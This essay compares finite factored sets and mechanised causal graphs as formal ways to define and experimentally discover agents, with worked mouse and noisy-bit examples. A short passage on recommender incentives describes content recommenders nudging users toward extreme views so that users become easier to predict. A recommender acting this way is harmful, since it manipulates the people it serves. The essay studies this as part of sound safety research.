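# Finite factored sets and mechanised causal graphs as ways to define and discover agents

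## The problem of finding agents, and two proposals

An agent is a system that acts for the sake of the effects its actions have. Models in economics, game theory and artificial intelligence mostly take the agent as given. The modeller writes down who decides, what the options are and what the decider wants, and then works out the choice. Two recent mathematical frameworks start before the agent is specified. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) describes the possible worlds as a product of independent parts and derives notions of time and independence from that product. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal graphs with an extra layer of variables to define an agent and to test for one by experiment. Scott Garrabrant did his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, and most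 of the Kenton group worked at the AI company DeepMind.

### A rock and a firm

Agents are harder to identify in real systems than in an economics textbook, which names the firm and its aim. A person may plan carefully in one setting and be as easy to steer as a tool in another. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards, may consist of several components that are not agents on their own, and its engineers may train it in phases with different goals, so that goal-directed behaviour appears only in the whole system. Safety researchers draw diagrams that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and use them to work out what a system has an incentive to do. If they mark the wrong variable, they get the incentives wrong too. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the diagram with little justification.

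"Discovering Agents" uses a rock and a firm to show why optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it is optimal for reducing the flow of water. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, so its price is optimal too. An observer can't tell these two kinds of system apart just by watching them while the pipe and the customers stay the same. The observer has to change something. If the pipe is made wider, the rock stays the same size. If the customers are made more sensitive to price, the firm will probably set a different price.

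This test works only if the firm finds out about the change, a condition that causes trouble in several of the later cases. A firm that never hears that its customers have become fussier keeps the old price, so by this test it would be indistinguishable from a rock.

Earlier accounts of agency have difficulty at about this point. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system is an agent when it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective. For cyberneticians such as Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby, an agent adapts its behaviour to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues see their definition as an alternative to these two accounts or an elaboration of them, depending on how one reads them. They object more sharply to Orseau and co-authors (2018), who define an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by stating the objective it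 optimises. If the system makes a single left-or-right choice, its behaviour already has the shortest possible description, so stating an objective cannot shorten it. The criterion also depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock may count as an agent. This second objection is more serious because, unlike the first, it does not weaken as behaviour gets richer.

Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. This definition does not separate the agent from its surroundings. Flint added that the system should be redirectable, but Kenton and colleagues doubt that this identifies the decision, because intervening on almost any variable changes where the system ends up.

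### Graphs, equations and interventions

A variable is a quantity that can take different values, such as a price. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A structural causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it, also gives each variable a fixed equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and some random noise.

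Suppose a firm charges a price P for its product. It sells S = 100 − 10P + N units, where N is random daily variation, and the stock left in its warehouse is L = 200 − S − B, where B is the number of units that broke. The causal graph is the chain P → S → L.

An intervention replaces the equation of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. In a hard intervention, the new equation is a constant. For example, if the authorities ration the product, S is 50 whatever the price, and the arrow from P to S disappears. In a soft intervention, the new equation is another function, such as S = 100 − 20P + N, which makes customers twice as sensitive to price.

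The soft intervention shows that an ordinary causal model, here the graph P → S → L, leaves out how the firm's choice of price depends on customers' response. Suppose that the product costs nothing to make. Average revenue is then P(100 − 10P), which peaks at a price of 5, so the modeller writes the equation P = 5. After the change, average revenue is P(100 − 20P), and a firm that knows about the change will cut its price to the new peak, 2.50. The model still predicts a price of 5, because the modeller wrote the firm's decision as a fixed equation, which the intervention does not change.

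### Independence and d-separation

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for someone who already knows the third. In the chain P → S → L, price and remaining stock are dependent, because a high price suggests poor sales and therefore a lot of unsold stock. But someone who already knows the sales figure learns nothing more about the stock from the price.

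Pearl's criterion of d-separation lets us read such facts off the arrows, without any numbers. Two variables are d-separated, given some set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the middle node of a chain, such as S here, blocks the path, and so does knowing a common cause. A common effect blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something further downstream of it. Suppose the weather W also influences sales, so that P → S ← W, and the firm sets its price without regard to the weather. Price and weather are then independent, but they become dependent once we know the sales figure, because high sales in bad weather suggest that the price was low.

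Two assumptions tie a graph to data. The Markov condition is that every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. Researchers who infer causes from statistics usually want both. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show in *Factored space models* that in general no graph satisfies both when some variables are exact functions of others. Such variables are very common when the same thing is described at two levels of detail. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles. Replacing detailed variables with a function of them that keeps less information is called coarse-graining.

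### Partitions, and agents inside their world

Causal graphs also need somebody to supply the list of variables. Garrabrant points out that Pearl's method depends on this list much more than is acknowledged, since it infers the order of events from statistics and a prior decision about how to divide the situation into variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom is reasoning from the wrong variables, and careful statistics on those variables will not correct the mistake.

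His alternative starts from a bare set of possible worlds. A partition divides that set into parts that do not overlap and together cover everything. It acts as a variable whose values are the parts. For the throw of a die, the worlds are the six faces, and {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} form the partition "odd or even". "Which face?" is a finer partition, with one face in each part. The partition into odd and even is coarser, and anyone who knows the face also knows the parity. Because no variables are chosen in advance, there are very many possible ones, and even six faces allow 203 partitions.

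*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which predates both frameworks, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and no clean boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else. She is smaller than her world and cannot model it in full. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings.

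Emmy is an embedded agent. Her world may contain copies of her, or machines that predict her. "The best action" is also hard to define for her. If she is certain she will not do B, then B has probability zero, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given B divides zero by zero. Humans are embedded in this sense, and so is any AI system that runs on hardware in the world it affects.

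### The two proposals

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy, the rule they use to choose an action based on the available information, if their actions affected the world differently. They make the definition testable by giving each ordinary variable a companion variable that represents how it depends on its causes, and by allowing arrows between the companions. An arrow runs from "how customers respond to price" to "how the firm sets its price", but none runs from the width of the pipe to the size of the rock. An experimenter who can alter the companion variables and let the system find out about the changes can recover these arrows and use them to draw a diagram that marks decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that the agents choose optimally.

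Garrabrant proposes describing worlds with finite factored sets. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds with a list of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one world. A grid of points is a simple example, with columns as one factor and rows as the other, because each column meets each row at exactly one point. One can think of the factors as independent sources of randomness from which everything else in the world is computed. Two variables are independent if they depend on no common factor, and one variable comes before another in time if it depends on only some of the other's factors. Garrabrant uses this framework to define further concepts, including what it means for a choice to take account of an observation.

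The two proposals answer different questions. Kenton and colleagues define "agent" and give a procedure for checking the definition. Garrabrant offers a language for choice, observation and time, but does not use it to define an agent. He writes that a partition can be thought of as an agent, with its parts as the options, but his definitions apply equally to partitions that nobody would call agents. This is deliberate, since he told Filan in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* that part of his aim was "to not have to make that choice of what counts as an agent". He also said he was somewhat more confused about how to define agents than before he had factored sets.

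Garrabrant's informal idea is that agency is a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's model of the future. Kenton and colleagues list this among earlier characterisations of agency and think their own definition matches it closely, since in their graphs an arrow runs from the effects of an action back to the rule that selects the action. Mechanised causal graphs therefore arguably contain the clearest formal version of Garrabrant's idea. He had what he called a vague hope of recovering it from factored sets, perhaps by using several notions of time that disagree with one another.

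MIRI (2021) published the transcript of Garrabrant's introductory talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, on 23 May 2021. In the talk, he described his main strategy as developing a theory of agents embedded in their environment. The paper with the proofs followed in September. Kenton and colleagues released their paper on 17 August 2022, and a version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. In December 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues restated finite factored sets as "factored space models", using the more familiar terms of random variables. Matthias Mayer recast the formalism and Magdalena Wache wrote most of the text. The paper's conclusion cites Kenton and colleagues and suggests that a theory of causality across levels of abstraction may help in understanding agents, but the paper does not define them either.

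### Three questions for the cases

Judging the frameworks by which definition of agency is better would therefore decide the comparison in advance. It is fairer to describe the same concrete systems in each framework, as far as possible, and compare the results. Three questions matter for this comparison.

Both frameworks handle an agent like Alexei fairly easily. It is less clear how they handle cases of embedding in which the world contains a copy or a prediction of the agent, so that the agent's choice seems to influence something that happened before it.

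Coarse-graining raises another problem: whether an agent is present might depend on which variables one chooses, and one would then have to justify that choice. Kenton and colleagues assume a fixed list of variables and a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting each of them. Garrabrant built his framework largely because he thought that causal graphs work poorly when some variables are abstract versions of others.

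The last is detection. A researcher with a trained AI system may want to find out whether it is an agent and what it is trying to achieve. She would need to know what to change, what to measure, and how the system would learn of the change if its training is already over.

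## A mouse on ice, analysed with a mechanised causal graph

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle square and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse lands on the side it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse can't see the cheese before it moves.

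Three variables describe a round. D is the mouse's choice, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is the chain D → X → U.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can land on the right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find it there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance is 0.70. A mouse that chooses left has a chance of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so right is the better choice. If the experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two totals swap and the mouse should choose left.

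Changing the ice can reverse the best choice too. If the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability p, and the cheese is on the right with probability q, then choosing right rather than left changes the chance of getting cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore better when p and q are both above or both below one half, left is better when one is above and the other below, and the choice makes no difference when either equals one half.

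| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance after choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

### Mechanism variables

A game graph is a causal graph that also labels each variable as a decision, a utility (a quantity an agent tries to make large) or, if it is neither, a chance variable. In the mouse's game graph, D is a decision, X is a chance variable and U is a utility. The graph doesn't show that the mouse would choose differently if p or q were different.

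A mechanised structural causal model adds this information. Its variables fall into two groups of equal size. The object-level variables, here D, X and U, take a value in each round. The mechanism variables, written D̃, X̃ and Ũ, specify how each object-level variable depends on its object-level causes. X̃ holds the value of p and Ũ the value of q. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, which is just "go right" or "go left" because the mouse observes nothing before it moves.

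Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable as a parent. Arrows may also run from one object-level variable to another, as in the original chain, and from one mechanism to another. Mechanism arrows may form a loop, because in a game each player's rule can depend on the other's, but object-level arrows must not.

Giving each variable a companion is an older idea. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid drew graphs with a "parameter variable" for each ordinary variable. He acknowledged that these parameter variables could be linked, but did not study the links. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) built a theory of games around such links. Game theorists usually leave the method of solving a game outside the model. Hammond and colleagues included it by drawing arrows from the parameters of the game to the players' decision rules. Their models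 start with the decisions and utilities already marked, while Kenton and colleagues try to identify them by experiment.

The arrow X̃ → D̃ means that the mouse's decision rule depends on how slippery the floor generally is, not that the mouse observes a slip before choosing. Such an observation would appear as an object-level arrow into D, and this graph has none. According to Kenton and colleagues, an earlier paper on agents whose actions a human can override drew the decision rule as an ordinary variable, which made the agent appear to observe the override in advance.

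### Changes the mouse can learn about

The experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Suppose she puts the same mouse on the ice many times, and the mouse adjusts its rule using only what happened in earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, she makes a change that lasts through all the rounds, such as setting q to 0.1, and then lets the mouse learn. To intervene on an object-level variable, she interferes in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, for example by carrying it to the left-hand square, so it has no chance to adapt.

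If the cheese probabilities change for one round only, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If they change permanently, the mouse learns to go left and its chance rises back to 0.70. Hammond and colleagues call the first change a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the agents settle on their rules, and the second a pre-policy intervention, because it comes before. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to interventions that only some of the agents can see.

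The experimenter measures a mechanism by watching many rounds after the mouse's behaviour has settled. Strictly speaking, she would need infinitely many.

Repetition also explains where the mechanism arrows come from. An appendix to "Discovering Agents" works through a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Over two rounds, the graph contains an ordinary causal path in which the round-1 reward mechanism affects the round-1 reward, which affects the algorithm's decision rule in round 2. Kenton and colleagues remove the round-1 choice and reward from the graph, which reduces the path to a single arrow from the round-1 reward mechanism to the round-2 decision rule. They then merge the round-1 and round-2 versions of each mechanism into one variable. Intervening on a merged variable means setting it in both rounds, while observing it means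 looking only at its round-2 value. The merged graph therefore has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule without any backwards causation.

Ryan Carey criticised the division into two kinds of variable in a comment on the summary that Kenton and colleagues posted on the AI Alignment Forum. He wrote that anyone who applies the definition to a physical system must first know what counts as a policy. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but replied that for a repeated game the appendix derives the division from the object-level variables alone.

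Roman Leventov raised a harder problem in a response to Kenton and colleagues. The mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it, so he would draw arrows from what happens in a round to the mouse's beliefs about mechanisms. The bandit derivation resolves this for a mouse that learns only between rounds, because it absorbs those arrows. It does not help with an agent that changes its rule partway through a round in response to a single event, as people often do, because the model needs a clean separation between when the rule forms and when it applies.

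### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by what they call leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, then changes only W and checks whether the probabilities for V change. If they change under at least one setting of the other fixed variables, she draws the arrow. She repeats this for every ordered pair of variables.

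The mouse's six variables make thirty ordered pairs, seven of which have an arrow. D affects X, and X affects U. There is no arrow from D to U, because once the mouse's position is fixed, its choice does not affect whether it gets the cheese. Each of the three mechanisms affects its own object-level variable. The other two arrows run between mechanisms. With p fixed at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. With q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 also changes the rule, so there is an arrow X̃ → D̃. Neither arrow runs in reverse, because changing the mouse's rule does not change p or q.

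The mouse can respond even while the experimenter holds D, X and U fixed, because she fixes them only in a single round after the learning is over, when the mouse has already formed its rule.

With complete data on the effects of all interventions, this procedure recovers the correct graph, even if the graph contains loops. The proof takes one line, because an arrow in a structural causal model means exactly this kind of dependence. Algorithm 1 applies the procedure to all the variables and checks the result. If it finds a forbidden arrow, such as one from an object-level variable to a mechanism, it stops and reports that the system is not a mechanised model. Leventov's agent that changes its mind in the middle of a round would presumably trigger this error.

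### Two cutting tests

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way of getting it. Algorithm 1 distinguishes these two kinds of response by repeating the experiment with parts of the system disconnected. To disconnect a variable from its causes, the experimenter sets the variable's mechanism so that the causes no longer affect it. For instance, she could replace the ice with a machine that throws the mouse left or right at random, regardless of its choice. She makes the change through the mechanism so that the mouse can learn about it.

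An arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms is terminal if it passes two tests. In the first, the experimenter disconnects W from everything it directly affects, and Ṽ must still respond to W̃ for at least one way of making the cut. In the second, she disconnects V from everything it directly affects, and Ṽ must no longer respond to W̃ for every way of making the cut.

The first test of the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule, X̃ → D̃, disconnects X from U. The experimenter hands out cheese with a fixed probability wherever the mouse lands. Position no longer affects the mouse's chance of getting cheese, so a mouse that knows this has no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow therefore disappears, which shows that X is only a means to something else.

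The arrow from the cheese to the rule, Ũ → D̃, passes the first test trivially, because U has no further effects to disconnect. For the second test, the experimenter uses the throwing machine. If it throws the mouse right half the time, the chance of cheese is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 for either choice. The mouse cannot improve its chances by responding to q, so it stops responding. The arrow therefore passes both tests and is terminal.

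The second test excludes variables that respond for no purpose. Suppose the motor that moves the cheese also cools the floor, so that changing q changes the ice. This creates an arrow Ũ → X̃ that passes the first test, since U still affects nothing. Now the experimenter disconnects the mouse's position from its reward. Running the motor harder still makes the floor icier, so the response persists and the arrow fails the second test. Suppose instead that a hidden keeper who wants the mouse to be fed adjusts the ice whenever the cheese moves. Once position has no effect on the reward, the keeper has no reason to adjust the ice, so the response stops. The same arrow is now terminal, and the algorithm will treat the slipperiness of the floor as a decision.

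Leventov pointed out that the formal definition of the second test in "Discovering Agents" requires a decision's response to disappear after the cut. The paper's informal description can mislead a reader here because it suggests looking for a mechanism that "still responds".

### From arrows to agents, and back

Algorithm 2 turns the labelled graph into a game graph. If a terminal arrow runs from W̃ to Ṽ, V is a decision and W is a utility. All other variables are chance variables. The algorithm gives the same colour to decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect, directly or through a series of such arrows, and each colour stands for one agent. The mouse's graph has only one terminal arrow, Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable, and D and U belong to the same agent. A modeller would have drawn the same game graph by hand, but this one is derived from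 experiments that somebody could carry out.

Algorithm 3 goes the other way and derives the mechanised graph from a game graph. It relies on a 2003 test by the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, which determines whether one player's rule matters to another player's best choice. Hammond and colleagues extended the question from players' rules to all the parameters of the game. To test whether the mechanism of V matters for decision D, the algorithm adds an extra parent to V and checks whether this parent is d-separated from the utilities downstream of D, given D and whatever the agent observes. If it is not, the algorithm draws an arrow from Ṽ to D̃. In the mouse's case, an extra parent of X is connected to U through X, and an extra parent of U is connected to U directly, so the algorithm draws arrows to D̃ from both X̃ and Ũ.

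An arrow is terminal when V is one of the agent's utilities and some path leads from D to V without passing through another utility. The 2022 pseudocode appears to omit the condition that V be a utility, although the surrounding text includes it. Without this condition, the algorithm would mark position as one of the mouse's goals.

Theorem 2 shows that converting a game graph to a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3, and then back with Algorithm 2, recovers the original. Theorem 3 shows the same for converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back, under the extra condition that every mechanism with an incoming arrow has an incoming terminal arrow. The motor that cools the floor violates this condition. A game graph cannot represent its arrow Ũ → X̃, so Algorithm 3 cannot restore it.

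This loss of information can lead to a wrong safety conclusion. Everitt and colleagues (2021) considered content recommenders that nudge users towards extreme views because this makes the users easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the game graph, the user's changed opinions do not lead to the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. But engineers commonly build such a user model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the policy trained on them. The mechanised graph then contains a path from "how opinions respond to content" through "how clicks are predicted" to the recommender's decision rule.

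Kenton, Everitt and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives based on a game graph is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. Leventov thinks the mistake was to put the user model among the object-level variables in the original diagram, when it was a mechanism variable all along. Either way, the error was in the choice of diagram, so checking the reasoning that started from the diagram would not have revealed it.

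### Theorem 1 and its five assumptions

Under five assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the true game graph, including all its arrows, all its decisions and utilities, and its division into agents (Theorem 1).

Assumption 1 links each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, except those it affects only through another of that agent's utilities. Each agent must then form one connected cluster, with at least one decision and one utility, and no two agents may share a cluster. Under Assumption 2, every agent does the best it can for its utilities in every situation it might face, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms. The agents must therefore find out what she has done. Assumption 3 is that agents break ties by ranking their decision rules in a fixed order and always taking the first of the equally good ones. Assumption 4 is that only the mechanisms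 of decisions have incoming terminal arrows. Assumption 5 is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way she likes.

The mouse example shows how the proof uses these assumptions. Assumption 1 guarantees a path from D to a utility. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make every variable on this path copy the one before it. She removes the ice and puts the cheese on the right every time, so that U is 1 exactly when the mouse chooses right. By Assumption 2, the mouse chooses right. She then reverses the last step of the path by putting the cheese on the left every time, and the mouse chooses left. The arrow Ũ → D̃ therefore exists and passes the first test. When she disconnects D from X, all decision rules are equally good, so the proof needs Assumption 3, which makes the mouse break ties in a fixed order. If it broke ties arbitrarily, it might happen to switch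 sides when the cheese moved, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that its decision rule still responded. With a fixed order, the mouse keeps choosing the same side, and the arrow passes the second test.

The proof also has to show that a variable such as X is not identified as a utility. If it were, there would be a terminal arrow from its mechanism to another mechanism, which by Assumption 4 must be a decision rule. By Assumptions 2 and 3, that rule changes only if changing X's mechanism affects the agent's expected utility. But the experimenter has disconnected X from everything it affects, and X itself is not a utility, so expected utility is unaffected and the rule does not change.

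Assumption 5 also matters if the mouse can smell the cheese but ignores the smell because it has found it unreliable. The experimenter would then see no connection between smell and choice, although the true game graph has an arrow from smell to choice because the mouse could use that information. To reveal this arrow, she has to impose a decision rule that depends on the smell and check that the choice then depends on it too. This is easy in a computer simulation, and Kenton and colleagues mention simulations as the most promising place for automatic discovery. It is much less clear how to impose an arbitrary decision rule on a live mouse.

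The theorem depends on Assumption 4 more than the assumption's modest wording suggests. It states that the algorithms never label a non-decision as a decision, and the proof of this part relies only on Assumption 4. The algorithms identify a decision by an incoming terminal arrow, and the assumption is that only decisions have one, so this half of the result is close to true by definition. The assumption excludes cases like the hidden keeper, who gives the floor's mechanism a terminal arrow although the modeller regards the floor as a chance variable. One could reasonably reply that the algorithm has detected a real decision that the modeller left out. Whether a label counts as an error depends on which variables are in the graph.

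Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption restrictive and the others more benign. They give two cases that violate it. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly, and both have the same utility. Algorithm 1 draws what they believe is the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 then colours all the decisions alike and reports one agent instead of two. The same would happen with the mouse and its keeper. In the other case, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility. The second agent chooses without observing the first's choice, and its own choice affects both utilities. Because no directed path leads from the first agent's decision to its own utility, the algorithm classifies both as chance variables. The first agent could still influence its utility through the effect of its decision rule on the other agent's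 rule, but Assumptions 2 and 3 rule out agents that reason in this way. The same difficulty arises with agents whose choices others predict.

An experimenter who only wants to avoid missing a decision can manage with much less. Kenton and colleagues list four conditions:

- The graph must include the utility, or at least some variable on the path from the decision to the utility.
- That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.
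- The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy.
- She must make them in such a way that the agent's policy can respond.

Each of these four conditions can fail for the mouse. A mouse that has just eaten may not care about cheese. An experimenter who varies q only between 0.9 and 0.6 will see no response even from a perfectly rational mouse, because going right is best at both values. She has to move q across one half to change which direction is best. If all four conditions hold, Algorithm 2 will find the decision, but it may also wrongly label other variables as decisions. A negative result from a well-designed experiment is therefore more trustworthy than a positive one, so long as the experimenter has good reason to think the system could have learnt of the change.

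The published claims became more cautious. Kenton and colleagues' 2022 preprint, last revised a week after its release, announced an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data" in its abstract. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the abstract of the 2023 journal article, in which the algorithm discovers "the presence of agents" "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Both abstracts include the claim to have the first formal causal definition of agents. The added words make explicit what Theorem 1 always required, that somebody has already chosen the variables and that the assumptions hold.

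### Why the rock fails

The rock in the pipe needs only two object-level variables, the size of the rock R and the flow of water F, with an arrow R → F. Widening the pipe changes F̃, the way the flow depends on the size of the rock, but not R̃. No arrow runs from F̃ to R̃, so the cutting tests don't apply. Algorithm 2 therefore finds no decision or utility, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

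At the original odds, a mouse that always turned right from habit would get the cheese as often as one that had worked out the best choice. When q drops to 0.1, the habitual mouse still turns right, and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 0.30. Because it doesn't adapt to the change, it isn't an agent under this definition, and neither is the rock.

### The principle of independent mechanisms

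Much of the research on causality assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms. This assumption is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states it, a change in one mechanism neither influences any other mechanism nor gives information about it. The usual example is altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in how much of their land is high, but the physical law that relates height to temperature is the same everywhere, and someone who learns the law learns nothing about a particular country's terrain. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), the principle follows if the variables' noise terms are independent and each equation is autonomous, meaning that it stays the same when others change. Machine learning researchers rely on the principle to infer the direction of causation and to build models that still work when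 conditions change.

The mouse violates both halves of the principle. A change in the cheese odds influences the mouse's decision rule. The rule also gives information about the other mechanisms, since anyone who sees a well-informed mouse settle on going right can infer that (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is not negative. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that matters to that rule. They expect it to fail in data about societies and in data from reinforcement-learning systems still in training.

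They can reject the principle and still use standard methods of causal discovery because a mechanised model is itself a structural causal model, with twice as many variables as the original. The equation for D̃, "go right if (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive", does not change during the experiments. The mechanism that seems to change without an intervention on it in the three-variable model is itself a variable in the six-variable model, where it changes in response to its causes.

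A dependence between mechanisms does not prove that there is an agent. *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* (2023) simulated a chain of three genes, G1 → G2 → G3, in which each gene's activity takes time to affect the next. An intervention on G1 changed the measured relation between G2 and G3, although it did not change how G3 is regulated. The dependence appeared because the analysis treated a process that unfolds over time as static. The first cutting test would probably remove the arrow for this dependence, because G1 affects G3 only through G2, so the arrow should vanish once G2 stops responding to G1.

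The algorithm's label for an immune response could depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses a virus and a patient's immune response as an example of a mechanism that changes without an intervention on it, because the response adapts to past exposures. In a graph with only these two variables, the immune response affects nothing further, so the second cut has nothing to disconnect. The adaptation continues, and the algorithm labels the response a chance variable. If the modeller added the patient's health, the response would count as a decision, provided that the immune system adapts to the response's effect on health and would stop adapting without that effect. Kenton and colleagues could accept this, since their definition does not require an agent to have a mind. Readers who find it absurd would be disagreeing with the definition,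 which the algorithm would have applied correctly.

Their theory keeps a weaker form of the principle as Assumption 4. Mechanisms other than decision rules may depend on one another, as the motor and the ice do, provided that the dependence does not look purposeful. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives conditions under which independent mechanisms rule out agency. It compares a detailed model with a simplified, higher-level model of the same system. If the detailed mechanisms behind a high-level variable are independent, and the simplification never merges different values of that variable's causes, then the variable cannot be an agent in any non-trivial sense. Under these conditions, a modeller cannot create an agent merely by describing independent parts more coarsely. The proof does not cover simplifications that merge values of the causes.

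## Two bits and their parity, analysed with a factored set

The mouse experiments use interventions to find the arrows between variables that somebody has chosen. Garrabrant wants to do without both the interventions and the chosen variables. His observer has only a set of possible worlds and a probability for each, and she tries to work out from these what depends on what, and in which order.

In this example, a sender transmits one bit to a receiver over a noisy line. The bit is 1 with probability 0.3, and the line flips it with probability 0.2, regardless of its value. Let X be the bit sent, Y the bit received and V their parity, which is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. V therefore records whether the line flipped the bit. The four combinations of X and Y are the possible worlds.

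| World | X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

X and V are independent, because the probability that both are 1 is 0.06, which is 0.3 × 0.2. X and Y are dependent. Y is 1 with probability 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38, so if X and Y were independent, the world 11 would have probability 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114, but its probability is 0.24. V and Y are also dependent.

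The observer knows the four worlds and their probabilities but does not know about the sender or the line. Can she tell that the first bit came before the second?

### The four factorisations

A factorisation is the list of factors in a factored set, and every factor must have at least two parts. X and V form a factorisation of the four worlds, because a value for each always leaves exactly one world. For example, "the first bit is 1" and "the bits differ" together leave only the world 10. The set has four factorisations in all:

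- X and Y
- X and V
- Y and V
- a single factor that puts each world in a part of its own, which Garrabrant calls the trivial factorisation.

Every factor must divide the worlds into parts that each contain the same number of worlds, as Garrabrant noted in his talk *Finite Factored Sets*. Multiplying the number of parts in each factor gives the total number of worlds. The two parts of X contain two worlds each, although their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

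Six worlds have 61 factorisations, the trivial one and 60 ways of arranging them in a grid of two rows and three columns. Eight worlds have 1,681. A prime number of worlds has only the trivial factorisation, so the count is 1 for 23 worlds but more than 4 × 10²¹ for 24. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these counts, and added one in April 2021.

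Each factorisation is a hypothesis about where the randomness comes from. If the factors are X and V, two independent draws determine the world, one for what the sender transmits and one for whether the line flips it. If the factors are X and Y, the two bits are independent of each other. The table rules out X and Y as factors because they are dependent, and it rules out Y and V for the same reason. The trivial factorisation is consistent with the table, but only because it is compatible with any probabilities, so it doesn't explain why X and V are independent.

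### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, so a constant has an empty history. With X and V as the factors, the history of X is {X} and the history of V is {V}. The history of Y is {X, V}, because the received bit depends on both what was sent and whether it was flipped.

A variable always has a single smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose that two different sets of factors each determine the variable. Changing every factor outside the first set leaves the variable unchanged, and so does then changing every factor outside the second. Only the factors common to both sets have stayed fixed, so those factors alone determine the variable.

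Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X and V are orthogonal, but neither is orthogonal to Y, whose history contains both the factor X and the factor V. One variable is before another in structural time if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. X and V are therefore both strictly before Y, and neither is before the other.

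A different factorisation gives a different order. If the factors were X and Y, both bits would be strictly before their parity. Under the trivial factorisation all three variables have the same history, so none is strictly before another.

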